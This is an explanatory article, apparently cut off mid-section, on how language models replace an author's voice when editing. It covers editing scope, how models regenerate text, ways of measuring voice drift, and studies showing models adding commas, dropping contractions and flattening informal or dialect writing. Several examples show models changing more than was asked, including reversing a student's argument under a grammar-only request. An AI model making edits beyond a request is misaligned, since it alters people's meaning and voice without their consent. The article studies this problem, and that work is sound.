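# Why language models replace an author's voice when editing: default style, vague requests and long contexts

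## What does it mean to edit a text and leave it the author's?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often paste in an email, an essay or a report and ask for corrections. The draft may come back free of mistakes but no longer sound like the person who wrote it. Whether that is a fault depends on what the person wanted, because "editing" can mean anything from small corrections to extensive rewriting.

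Here is a short made-up paragraph, mistakes included:

> My uncle sold the boat in March, he never told anyone why. Forty years he had her. She leaked, she stank of deisel, and I have never been so fond of a thing that tried so regular to drown me. Me and my brother still go down to the slip some Sundays, to look at where she isnt.

A proofreader would fix two misspellings, "deisel" and "isnt", and stop there. A copyeditor would also attend to punctuation, grammar and usage:

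> My uncle sold the boat in March. He never told anyone why. Forty years he had her. She leaked, she stank of diesel, and I have never been so fond of a thing that tried so regularly to drown me. My brother and I still go down to the slip some Sundays, to look at where she isn't.

Someone rewriting the paragraph would treat it as raw material:

> In March, my uncle sold the boat he had owned for forty years, never explaining his decision. Although it leaked and smelled strongly of diesel, it held a special place in my heart. My brother and I still visit the slipway on Sundays to reflect on the memories it left behind.

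The rewrite contains no errors and keeps most of the facts, but it drops the joke about drowning. The boat is now "it", the abrupt little sentence about the forty years is now a clause, and a stock phrase about memories has replaced "where she isn't".

An *author's voice* consists of the habits of wording, rhythm, stance (attitude to the subject) and register (level of formality) that make a writer's text recognisably theirs. Studies measure only some of these habits.

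The *scope* of an edit is which parts of a text an editor may change, and how deeply. A *minimal edit* repairs an error and leaves all other wording alone, as when "isnt" becomes "isn't". A *fluency edit* makes correct wording smoother or more idiomatic, as when "Forty years he had her" becomes "He had owned her for forty years". *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) makes the same distinction in grammatical error correction, the research field that builds and tests systems for fixing mistakes in writing. In that field, fluency correction permits extensive rewording so that the result sounds native.

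*Over-editing* means making changes that the request did not call for. Karpo and Chernodub list its usual forms: synonym swaps, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses in passages that were already well formed. The rewritten boat paragraph is over-edited if the writer asked for a spelling check, but not if the writer asked for a fresh version. *Voice drift* is a measurable shift in an edited text away from its author's writing habits. One needless synonym is over-editing but probably too small to register as drift. A rewrite that the author asked for can cause a lot of drift without being over-editing.

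### What professional editors undertake to do

Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024) requires every editor to stay within the scope of the project and to keep voice, tone and register consistent without altering the intended meaning. Even in stylistic editing, where editors may reword sentences and paragraphs to refine them, they must "change only what is required". Copy editing is narrower and covers spelling, grammar, punctuation, usage and consistency. Proofreaders may correct egregious errors but should not do structural, stylistic or copy editing unless someone authorises it. Rewriting, which an appendix defines as writing new material from content that someone else supplies, falls outside all four stages of editing that the standards cover.

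*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the copyediting norm as small, targeted edits that preserve the author's original voice, citing Einsohn and Schwartz's 2019 handbook.

Not all professional bodies put the boundary in the same place. Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) counts rewording confusing or convoluted text as part of copyediting. But according to CIEP's *What is copyediting?*, copyeditors usually mark their edits with Track Changes in Word and ask the author, or an intermediary, to approve suggested rewording, so the author can see what changed and refuse it. Editors Canada likewise expects editors to negotiate the scope before they start, because the level of edit a client requests is sometimes not the level the text needs. These sources describe what editors ought to do and don't measure how well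 they do it.

Chatbots now receive a great many editing requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Writing made up 24% of use in July 2025, down from 36% a year earlier, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied, including translations and summaries. Requests to edit or critique supplied text were the largest category within writing, at 10.6% of all messages. Consumers sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a tenth of them would be roughly a quarter of a billion a day. Some of those users wanted only comments, and some had pasted in somebody else's text.

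### How a model edits

When a human editor marks a page, the unmarked text stays exactly as the author wrote it, without any effort from the editor. A model usually replaces the whole text with a new copy, so it has to reproduce even the sentences it should leave alone. It writes this copy in tokens, chunks of text that each correspond to roughly three-quarters of an English word.

Robinson (2026), in *Causal Edit Serialization*, compares two ways for a model to correct the sentence "She walk to school." In regeneration, the model writes "She walks to school." in full, followed by an end-of-text marker. In a localised edit, it writes a replace command, the position of the faulty word, and the new word "walks". According to *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026), a full rewrite has to generate the unchanged text as well as the new text, while token-level editing generates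 only the changed content.

U is normally much the larger of the two. The proofreader changed 2 of the 58 words in the boat paragraph, but a model that makes the same edit by regenerating the paragraph must produce all 58, including 56 that it should repeat unchanged. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) examined 154 edits to short documents, such as meeting notes and a scientific abstract, and 328 bug fixes in program code. Depending on the collection, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct results could be copied from the input in whole lines. Under a standard grammar prompt that Karpo and Chernodub tested, the model must reply with a copy of the original even when a sentence has no errors.

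Copying a draft is easy for a model because the draft is in its context, which is all the text it has in front of it as it writes, including instructions, other files and earlier messages. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The draft's own next word is usually much more probable than any other, but other words remain possible. After "Forty years he", where the draft continues with "had", a model might also give some probability to "owned" or "kept". Liu describes the model as "free to drift" on tokens that the edit should have left fixed.

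When a model edits a text by regenerating it, it can replace the author's words at every step, and small chances of a change add up. Suppose the model repeats each token faithfully with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then reproduces *n* tokens without a slip with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 1,000-word essay of about 1,330 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is about 26% if *p* = 0.999 and about 88% if *p* = 0.9999. These values of *p* are invented, and tokens aren't independent in practice, because one changed word can make the rest of the author's sentence no longer fit. Regeneration doesn't force a change, since the text will almost certainly come back intact if *p* is close enough to 1. The calculation also doesn't explain why a model would replace the author's words.

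Some experimental evidence suggests that the method of editing matters. *Reviser* (2026) compares a model that writes only the changed tokens with one that rewrites the whole input, each at 100 million and 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On test items that called for replacing slanted wording with neutral wording, the rewriter altered text it should have kept. It scored 49.0 and 57.2 on SARI, a measure that gives credit for words rightly kept, added and deleted, while the targeted editor scored 66.5 and 68.7. Returning the input unchanged would have scored 69.1, so neither model improved on leaving the text alone, but the rewriter did far more damage. However, the rewriter was better at correcting grammar, and part of the targeted editor's saving came from doing less. Both models are also tiny beside commercial ones, so the comparison doesn't show how large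 the effect is in a current chatbot.

Larger models can avoid rewriting the full text if they have the right tools. In search-and-replace editing, the model quotes a passage and supplies new wording, and ordinary software makes the swap. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, point out that such tools could in principle reduce accidental changes, because the model no longer regenerates the entire document. But a model with these tools may still use another method, and the models they gave these tools still favoured writing files over running code.

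Developers can also train a model to prefer one method of editing. *Introducing canvas*, published by OpenAI in the GPT-4o period, presents a document editor inside ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model to make targeted edits when users selected text in canvas, and otherwise to favour rewrites. It expected this behaviour to change, so the description may not apply to today's models. A later OpenAI help page explains how to highlight part of a document and ask for an edit to that part.

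Targeted replacement can also fail. A quoted passage may match more than one place in the document, and in Liu's tests search-and-replace instructions rebuilt the intended text exactly in only 81% to 94% of cases. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* reports that a model trained for search-and-replace produced an edit the software could apply in only 10.9% of 64 sentence-level editing tests. That model preserved the source very well, largely because most of its edits could not be applied. Selecting a passage limits where changes can occur, but the model still generates every word inside the selection anew.

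### Correctness, meaning and voice

An edit can change a text's correctness, meaning or voice separately. The copyedited boat paragraph became more correct and kept its meaning and nearly all of its voice. If an editor had changed "some Sundays" to "every Sunday", the paragraph would have kept its voice but changed in meaning.

Abdulhai and colleagues print examples of both kinds of loss, from student essays about self-driving cars that models revised after being given an expert's comments. One student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". The model, which was told to expand the essay, dropped the film and wrote of "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality". The claim is roughly the same, but the student's casual aside is gone. Another student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent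 cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. A model asked for a grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready. The new version is grammatical, but the student's reason has been reversed and no longer supports the conclusion, and without "perhaps" the conclusion is more certain than the one the student wrote.

Grammar and voice can't always be separated. "Me and my brother" and "tried so regular to drown me" break the rules of standard written English, but they are also part of how the narrator of the boat paragraph talks. The copyeditor above corrected both, and another might have queried them. Editors Canada expects copy editors to know when exceptions to the rules of punctuation are acceptable, for instance in fiction or advertising. A model that is asked to correct the grammar in a text like this one, and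 corrects every departure from the standard, will remove some of the voice even though it did exactly what was asked.

The distinction also affects how much we can learn about voice from an experiment. Laban and colleagues measure whether a document's content survives repeated editing. Their score for a recipe gives 40% of the weight to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips, and ignores changes in wording that preserve the meaning. A chatty recipe rewritten in the style of an instruction manual could therefore still score close to full marks. The usual scores for grammatical error correction measure which errors a system fixed and which of its changes were unnecessary. Unnecessary changes are good evidence of over-editing, but they don't by themselves show that the text now has a different voice.

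### Three conditions that could make replacement more likely

If a model has to reproduce a text to edit it, three things could plausibly affect how much of the author's voice comes through. The first is the model's *default style*, the style it tends towards when the prompt doesn't ask for another. This would influence which words the model puts in wherever it departs from the draft. The second is a vague request, such as "improve this" or "clean this up", which leaves the extent of the editing to the model, though some developers have written rules for interpreting such requests. The third is the amount of text in the context and the number of editing rounds. A longer document contains more words for the model to carry over unchanged. After the first round, the model usually works from its own previous output, which no longer contains the wording it replaced.

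## How can a change of voice be measured?

To test whether any of these conditions matters, researchers need a measure that changes when a text loses its author's voice. Nobody has one for voice as a whole, so researchers count edits, track particular habits of style, compute a distance between two texts, or check whether a program can still identify the author. Each of these substitutes can miss changes that a reader would notice at once.

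### Counting edits

The simplest measure is how much of the text changed. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use the word-level Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of words you would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the original into the edited version. They divide this by the length of the longer text. The proofread boat paragraph has 2 substitutions in 58 words, so it scores 0.03. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead add up the characters that an editor deleted and typed, and divide by the length of the original. If an editor deletes a sentence and retypes it with one word different, the first method counts one word and the second counts the whole sentence twice. Both papers call the result an "edit ratio", so edit ratios from different papers may not be comparable.

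A single total also doesn't show where the changes fell. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents a system for estimating how much of a text AI has edited, multiplies the share of the text that was edited by the intensity of the editing. In an invented example, lightly editing 80% of a text (intensity 0.25) and completely replacing 20% of it (intensity 1) both score 0.2, though the writer might not mind the light editing but object strongly to the replacement.

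The scores used in grammatical error correction start from two fractions. *Precision* (P) is the share of an editor's changes that the text needed. *Recall* (R) is the share of the needed changes that the editor made. A score called F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Suppose a paragraph has three errors. One editor makes 4 edits, 3 of them needed, so P = 0.75, R = 1 and F0.5 = 0.9375 / 1.1875 = 0.79. Another editor makes 12 edits, 3 of them needed, so P = 0.25, R = 1 and F0.5 = 0.3125 / 1.0625 = 0.29. Both corrected every error, but the second scores lower because nine of the edits were needless. An editor who made just 2 edits, both needed, would score 0.91 despite missing an error.

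An edit can score well and still lose the author's voice. For example, the answer key for the boat paragraph might list three errors: the comma after "March", "deisel" and "isnt". An editor could fix all three but also replace "so fond of a thing that tried so regular to drown me" with "so attached to a boat", which removes the joke. If the scoring program treats that replacement as one edit, this editor gets 0.79. Another editor who fixed the three errors and made nine trivial changes, such as "anyone" to "anybody", would get 0.29, even though the narrator would sound much the same.

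The answer key can also lower the score of an editor who preserves the voice. If the key lists "Me and my brother" and "regular" as errors too, an editor who corrects all five errors scores 1.0, while one who corrects the other three and leaves the narrator's dialect alone scores 0.88.

Scores based on counting edits can also differ from human judgements. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) examines ERRANT, a program that compares a system's edits with a reference correction. Its scores for twelve correction systems had a correlation of 0.39 with human judgements. When two sets of fluent human rewrites were added, the correlation fell to −0.58, meaning that ERRANT tended to reverse the human ranking. Ryu and colleagues trained a replacement that scores the corrected sentence for grammar, faithfulness to the meaning, and fluency, and its scores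 correlated far better with human judgements (0.93 and 0.98). But it doesn't score voice, so the smooth rewrite of the boat paragraph could do very well on grammar and fluency and lose only a little on faithfulness.

### Stylistic markers

Other researchers measure habits of style directly. The usual markers include *function words* (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but"), contractions, first-person pronouns, punctuation, word and sentence length, and vocabulary diversity (how little a writer repeats words). Researchers who identify anonymous authors treat such habits as fairly stable and distinctive to each writer. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tracks 13 of these markers as models rewrite 300 personal narratives.

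Some of them are easy to work out by hand for the boat paragraph and its full rewrite:

| Marker | Original | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns, share of words | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Contractions (counting "isnt") | 1 | 0 |
| Commas | 4 | 3 |
| Average word length, in letters | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Different words divided by total words | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 14.5 | 17.0 |

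The rewrite uses longer words and drops the only contraction. First-person pronoun use hardly changed, though the narrator now sounds like a different person. Average sentence length rose a little, but the bigger change is that the sentences are now nearly equal in length. The original's sentences have 12, 5, 23 and 18 words, and the rewrite's have 17, 16 and 18. None of the markers in the table measures the loss of the joke. The slight rise in vocabulary diversity may be partly due to the rewrite being shorter, since shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words. Van Nuenen uses diversity measures that depend less on length.

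One paragraph proves little, so studies average over many texts. *Cohen's d* expresses the average change in standard deviations:

d = (average after editing − average before editing) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the result depends heavily on which standard deviation the change is divided by. Suppose four writers use 1, 3, 5 and 7 contractions per 100 words, and an editor reduces these to 0.5, 2, 4 and 5.5. The average falls by 1. Pooled d divides that change by the standard deviation across texts, about 2.4, and gives −0.42. Paired d divides it by the standard deviation of the four changes, about 0.4, and gives −2.45. The pooled figure compares the change with the ordinary differences between writers, while the paired figure mostly reflects how consistent the change was. Van Nuenen uses pooled d for function words, vocabulary and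 punctuation, and paired d for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, so ranking all 13 effects in a single list would be a mistake.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If an editor makes plain writing fancier and fancy writing plainer, d may be close to zero even though every writer's style has changed.

Results also vary with a study's texts, models and prompts. Shan and colleagues had three open-weight models edit about 1,000 human-written documents, including encyclopedia pages, scientific abstracts and Reddit stories, with 31 different prompts. Vocabulary diversity rose only slightly across the 273,420 edited versions, whereas it rose a great deal in van Nuenen's narratives. Lexical density, roughly the proportion of words that carry content, changed most. Neither Shan and colleagues nor van Nuenen asked readers whether they noticed the difference, and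 van Nuenen describes the markers as proxies for voice.

### Distances between texts

Instead of choosing markers in advance, a researcher can compare all the words in two texts. Abdulhai and colleagues do this with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ Σ a(w) log₂[a(w) / m(w)] + ½ Σ b(w) log₂[b(w) / m(w)]

Here a(w) and b(w) are the word w's shares of the first and second texts, m(w) is the average of the two shares, and the sums run over every word. The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. If an editor takes words that make up a tenth of the author's text and replaces every occurrence with words the author never used, the divergence is 0.1. Some software reports the square root, which here is 0.32, so it is safest to compare figures only within one study.

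This measure picks up any change of vocabulary but ignores word order. An editor could shuffle the words in every sentence of the boat paragraph and the divergence would still be 0. The measure also doesn't separate style from subject matter. A student who adds a paragraph about car insurance will raise the divergence without sounding any different.

A *sentence embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two texts by treating their lists as directions in space and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. This is useful for checking whether an edit preserved the meaning, but it is a poor test of voice. In van Nuenen's experiment, the average similarity between stories and their rewrites was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending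 on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, but the stylistic markers had shifted substantially.

*Style embeddings* come closer to measuring voice. The networks that produce them learn from texts labelled by author to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart, even when the subject changes. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because a drop in similarity doesn't show whether the commas or the jokes changed.

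### Matching a text to its author

If an edited text still carries its author's habits, a program should be able to pick out the author, or the original, from a set of candidates. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, ran such a test to choose between six style embeddings. They used two texts from each of 81 people, all written without a model's help. For each text, the program ranked 81 candidates, one of which was the same person's other text. The best embedding put the right person first 45% of the time and in the top eight 83% of the time, against 1.2% and 9.9% by chance. Because the program often failed to rank the right person first even on unedited texts, a failure on an edited text may not be caused by the edit.

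Van Nuenen set an easier task: matching each rewritten story to its original among 300 candidates. The program compared patterns of characters and average word length. It found the right story for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. An unedited copy would match its original, so the rewriting caused these failures. However, a match also depends on the other candidates. A lightly edited story can fail to match if another candidate resembles it, and a heavily edited one can still match if its author's style is distinctive. A failed match also doesn't show which of the author's habits were lost.

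Park and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about using AI detectors to measure a change of voice, even though a text that sounds more like a machine presumably sounds less like its author. They ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, and the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After human professionals edited the manuscripts, some detectors rated them as more likely to be AI-written and others as less likely.

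### Choosing a human baseline

None of these measures has a natural threshold. Any edit changes some words, so a divergence of 0.25 means little until we know how much people change the same text. Researchers therefore compare a model's changes with a *human baseline*, the set of changes that people make. The result depends heavily on which people are chosen.

One option is to use a copyeditor's changes as a baseline. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions edited by a professional service, measuring style in a sample of 6,000 from 135,389 pairs dated 2018 to 2025. Editors made a median of 196 changes per document, yet average word length rose only from 5.20 to 5.25 characters, and average sentence length fell from 24.4 to 23.5 words. The ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.407 to 0.412. Evidently an editor can correct a great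 deal while barely changing these averages. However, academic prose leaves limited room for a personal voice, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. One of the three authors works for the editing company.

Another option is to compare a model's revision with the author's own. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in an experiment on student essays, using second drafts that the students wrote after an expert had commented on the first. The divergence between the students' two drafts was mostly about 0.2 to 0.3.

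An author, unlike a copyeditor, is free to abandon an argument or add a personal story, and whatever she writes is still hers. Her revision shows roughly how much the essay would have changed if she had done the work herself, which makes it a fair comparison when a model is asked to revise in response to comments. It is too lenient a standard when the model is asked to fix the grammar, because the model could replace as many words as the author did and seem normal, even though a copyeditor given the same instruction would have changed far fewer. A copyeditor's revision is too strict a standard when the request is to develop the essay's ideas.

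A model can also lose the author's voice while changing only as much of the text as the author would. When a student replaces a fifth of her words, the new ones are still her own, but a model may replace the same fifth with words she would never use.

### What writers notice

Researchers can also ask authors whether a text sounds like them. Baumler and colleagues did this alongside their style measurements in a preregistered study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from the 81 who finished and edited at least one draft. Participants chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and invented a few details for each. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, which participants spent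 at least two minutes editing to sound like themselves.

In this study, the model wrote the draft and the person edited it, which reverses the usual editing task. The results therefore show how much of a model's style survives a human edit, but they don't directly show how much of a person's voice survives a model's edit.

Reworking the drafts raised their similarity to the participant's own unaided writing by 0.55 (Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples) and lowered their similarity to model-written text by 0.41. The texts moved towards the participant's own style more than towards other participants' styles, so participants weren't just making the drafts sound generically human. But the finished texts were still much closer in style to model-written text than to the participants' own writing (g = −1.43). They were also closer to texts that other participants had reworked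 than to the same person's unaided writing. A second style embedding gave the same pattern.

Two published examples show how uneven the results were. One participant switched a bland apology for shouting in a restaurant to British spelling and added a regret about "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly". The text's measured similarity to that participant's own writing rose by 0.20. Another participant changed less than a tenth of the words in some wedding vows, for instance replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband", and the similarity fell slightly.

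Participants mostly didn't perceive the gap. In an exploratory comparison that wasn't preregistered, they rated their reworked texts, on average, as no less representative of their personal style than the ones they had written alone (g = 0.01). Across the reworked drafts, the ratings correlated only weakly with measured similarity (r = 0.24), so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

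It isn't clear whether the participants or the embedding misjudged the texts. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or may have noticed them and not cared. The embedding may also respond to features that have little to do with what people mean by sounding like themselves. The comparison used only two unaided texts per person, both from different tasks than the reworked ones. Since an apology and a eulogy by the same person may not sound alike, the embedding may have underestimated how closely the reworked texts matched each person's own style.

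In a user study, Abdulhai and colleagues found that writers who used a language model heavily felt a loss of voice. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 45 to work without a model and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Of those 55, 27 used it heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all to produce text. Heavy users agreed much less than people without a model with the statement "I felt the essay was written in my voice", a difference of roughly 1.4 standard deviations, calculated from the reported t(69) = 5.799. They also rated themselves as less creative, yet were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else. The other 28 gave ratings similar to those of people without a model.

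Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who cared less about the essay may have used the model more, and might have felt less attached to the result anyway. The study therefore doesn't establish that heavy use caused the whole difference.

The two sets of self-reports can both be right. Baumler's participants chose personal tasks, were told to make each draft sound like themselves, and judged the result right after working on it. Abdulhai's heavy users let a model generate much of an argumentative essay, and nobody asked them to restore their voice. Changing a text by hand may be enough to make it feel like one's own, even if its measurable style changes little. Authors would then be unreliable judges of drift in text they have just edited. Their satisfaction is an even weaker guide, since the heavy users were content with essays that they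 said didn't sound like them. Neither study used friends or relatives, who know how the writer normally sounds, as readers.

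## What style do models pull texts towards, and whose writing changes most?

If a model has a default style, its revisions should shift different people's writing in the same direction. Van Nuenen tested this on 300 personal stories, a kind of writing in which readers often treat small habits of wording as traces of a real person. The stories came from a collection of 1,568 first-person accounts. They were transcripts of road-trip oral histories, recollections written for a study of memory, and posts from Reddit and a Facebook confessions page. They averaged 244 words.

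In March 2026, van Nuenen sent each story to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the request "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." Two other prompts, a plain request to "rewrite" and a request to preserve the author's voice, produced broadly the same pattern.

### More commas, fewer contractions

On average, all 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models, and none of the 39 changes was small enough to put down to chance. These are the easiest ones to interpret, averaged over the three models:

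| Marker | Change after "improve" |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Average word length | +8.5% |
| Average sentence length | +7% |
| Function words, share of text | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

Some of the percentages look large because the starting numbers were small. Dashes were rare in the originals, and the share of stories with at least one rose from 26% to 72%. Commas went from about 8 per story to about 13. The measure of vocabulary diversity is roughly how many words you can read, on average, before the share of different words drops below 72%. That was around 50 words in the originals, so a rise of 53% takes it to about 75. The originals had between 3 and 4 contractions per 100 words, depending on where the stories came from, so a typical story lost two or three.

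The average change, ignoring direction, was d = 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. These averages mix pooled and paired d, so they are better for comparing the models than for judging how big the changes were. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude added nine. Claude's average sentence length also rose, so its versions must have been considerably longer than the originals.

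Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting on 50 stories at three settings of temperature, which controls how readily a model picks a less probable word. The pattern of changes was nearly identical each time (correlations above 0.96), so random word choice doesn't explain it.

Most of these changes make a story read less like speech and more like edited prose. But the rewrites also have more emotion words, which a more formal style wouldn't usually have. In some rewrites, the models added drama or literary phrasing that the narrator hadn't used.

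Some evidence suggests that people care about the features that changed. When participants in Baumler and colleagues' study edited a model's drafts to sound like themselves, they increased the number of contractions fivefold and removed 23% of the 254 em dashes. Models had made the opposite changes to van Nuenen's stories, reducing contractions and adding em dashes.

### From telling a story to looking back on it

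Van Nuenen also measured how narrators presented events. Clauses with verbs of action or perception became less common (d = −0.31), as did phrases such as "I walked" and "I saw" (−0.29). Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common (+0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58), while connectives such as "because" became less common (−0.47). The full rewrite of the boat paragraph ends with a similar change. Instead of looking at the place where the boat isn't, the brothers "reflect on the memories it left behind".

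These effects are small to medium, and the figure for connectives is less reliable than the others. When van Nuenen had the models rewrite the same stories three times, the connective counts were less consistent across runs than those for most other markers.

One of the paper's examples is by someone who has just broken up with a boyfriend they had known since Year 9. The original uses one long, barely punctuated sentence to cover the good terms, the phone call, the argument the couple kept having and the words "I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 splits this into three sentences, the last of which is "Even so, I am absolutely broken." It also corrects "reoccurring" to "recurring" and spells out every contraction, so that "I can't stop crying" becomes "I cannot stop crying".

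The rewrite keeps all the facts of the breakup, and a teacher might well prefer it. But the narrator now sounds like someone who has had time to think about it, rather than someone too upset to stop for breath. The rewrite also adds a "because", which goes against the average trend. Van Nuenen chose examples with large changes, so this one shows what the trend can do to a story but not what a typical rewrite looks like.

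### Do the stories become more alike?

A change in the average doesn't necessarily reduce variety. If a model removed one contraction per 100 words from everybody's stories, the average would fall but the writers would differ from one another as much as before. Van Nuenen therefore compared how much 58 features varied among the originals and among the rewrites. The features were the 13 markers plus finer-grained measures of words and sequences of letters.

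The stories became more alike, but most of the differences between them remained. The spread narrowed on 60% of the features for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini and 78% for Claude. For Claude, the median reduction in variance was 26%. On a combined measure, Claude's rewrites were on average only 9% closer to the centre of the group than the originals were.

The low scores in van Nuenen's source-matching test show that the rewrites moved a long way from their originals, but not how much of that movement was towards each other. The program seldom traced a rewrite to the right original, and a second version of the test, which used vocabulary and function words instead of letter patterns, did little better (15.7% for GPT-5.4, 2.3% for Claude and 0.3% for Gemini). A uniform shift can defeat this kind of matching even if nothing converges. If every story's words get longer by the same amount, each rewrite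 ends up closest to some other original that had long words to begin with.

Van Nuenen also measured how predictable the stories were to GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The average was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude's and 21.8 for Gemini's. The rewrites used a wider range of words, but in more predictable places. GPT-5.4 changed the 13 markers least but produced the most predictable text, so the model that changes a text least on one measure may not do so on another.

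### How far the results can be trusted

The models were asked to improve the stories, which allowed much more change than a request to proofread them would. Van Nuenen's figures therefore measure the direction in which the models changed the stories, but they don't measure the rate of over-editing.

The experiment also had no human editor for comparison. A person given the same request might well have added commas and spelled out contractions too. Park and colleagues found that professional editors barely changed average word length, but those editors were correcting academic manuscripts, which have few contractions to spell out. They weren't asked to improve informal writing such as a Reddit post about a breakup.

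The figures for any single story are unreliable because the texts are short. In a story of 244 words, one extra dash changes the dash rate a lot. Averages over 300 stories are much steadier, so van Nuenen presents the findings as patterns across the whole set, not as a test of one person's writing.

In a much larger experiment, Shan and colleagues found that editing increased the share of function words and reduced the share of content words (paired d = −3.10 for content words), whereas in van Nuenen's stories the share of function words fell. The three models in Shan's experiment also differed from one another. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made the spread of word frequencies more even, while the average across all three models was less even. GPT-OSS also made texts much easier to read on one standard readability score.

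Differences in models, texts and prompts could explain the disagreement. Shan and colleagues used older models and more varied texts, and their prompts ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail, with a target for how much of the text to change. The shift that van Nuenen found may be specific to current commercial models, to personal stories, or to prompts containing the word "improve".

Shan and colleagues also tested whether editing turns a person's text into a weaker version of what a model would write on its own. They trained a simple classifier on 14 features of style. It could tell an edited text from one a model had written from scratch 98% of the time, and from a human original 80% of the time. By these features, edited texts were closer to their human sources than to the models' own writing. A neural detector that read the full text could tell edited texts from originals 97%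 of the time, so editing leaves traces that the 14 features don't pick up.

### Different companies, different habits

Models from different companies have distinct habits when they write from scratch. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the company behind each text and list their evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Pooling the lists of evidence gives a rough profile of each company's style.

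According to these profiles, OpenAI's models hedge their claims, write in aphorisms and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Anthropic's models return to earlier motifs, end stories quietly and put spaces around their dashes. Google's models use many adjectives, intensifiers and stock phrases. The profiles come from new texts, not edits, and they rest on the reasons models gave for their guesses, which may not be the real ones. If the same habits carry over to editing, two models could both make a story less like speech but change its style in different ways.

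### The further from the default, the more there is to lose

How much a story changed depended partly on its original style. Contractions fell most in the oral histories (d = −1.15), less in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in the written recollections (−0.11). In one oral history, a health-insurance executive explains that his company has to predict what costs are "gonna be". Gemini, prompted only to "rewrite", changed this to "accurately forecasting healthcare costs".

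It makes sense that recollections changed least, because they were already the closest to edited prose, with the fewest contractions and the most varied vocabulary of the three groups. Van Nuenen also suggests that models pull both more and less formal texts towards a common level of formality, because contractions rose slightly in the recollections.

The evidence for this second idea is weak. A d of −0.11 is a small fall. The rise appears in a supplementary table for GPT-5.4 alone, where contractions also rise in the Reddit posts. Those posts already had the most contractions of the three groups, so a pull towards a common level should have lowered them. The paper is also inconsistent about which group changed most. In the main text it is the oral histories, but in the supplement the Reddit posts lost most on markers of voice, with the oral histories in between. The recollections changed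 least in both.

These groups differ in subject as well as formality, and whoever turned the oral histories into writing had already chosen what to keep. Even so, the results suggest that writers whose natural style is far from edited standard English risk losing the most of their voice. That would include many people who write in a dialect or a second language.

### Writing in African American English

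More than 30 million people speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. One of its rules is negative concord, which repeats the negative within a sentence, as in "ain't nobody". An editor who applies the rules of standard English will mark this repetition as a mistake.

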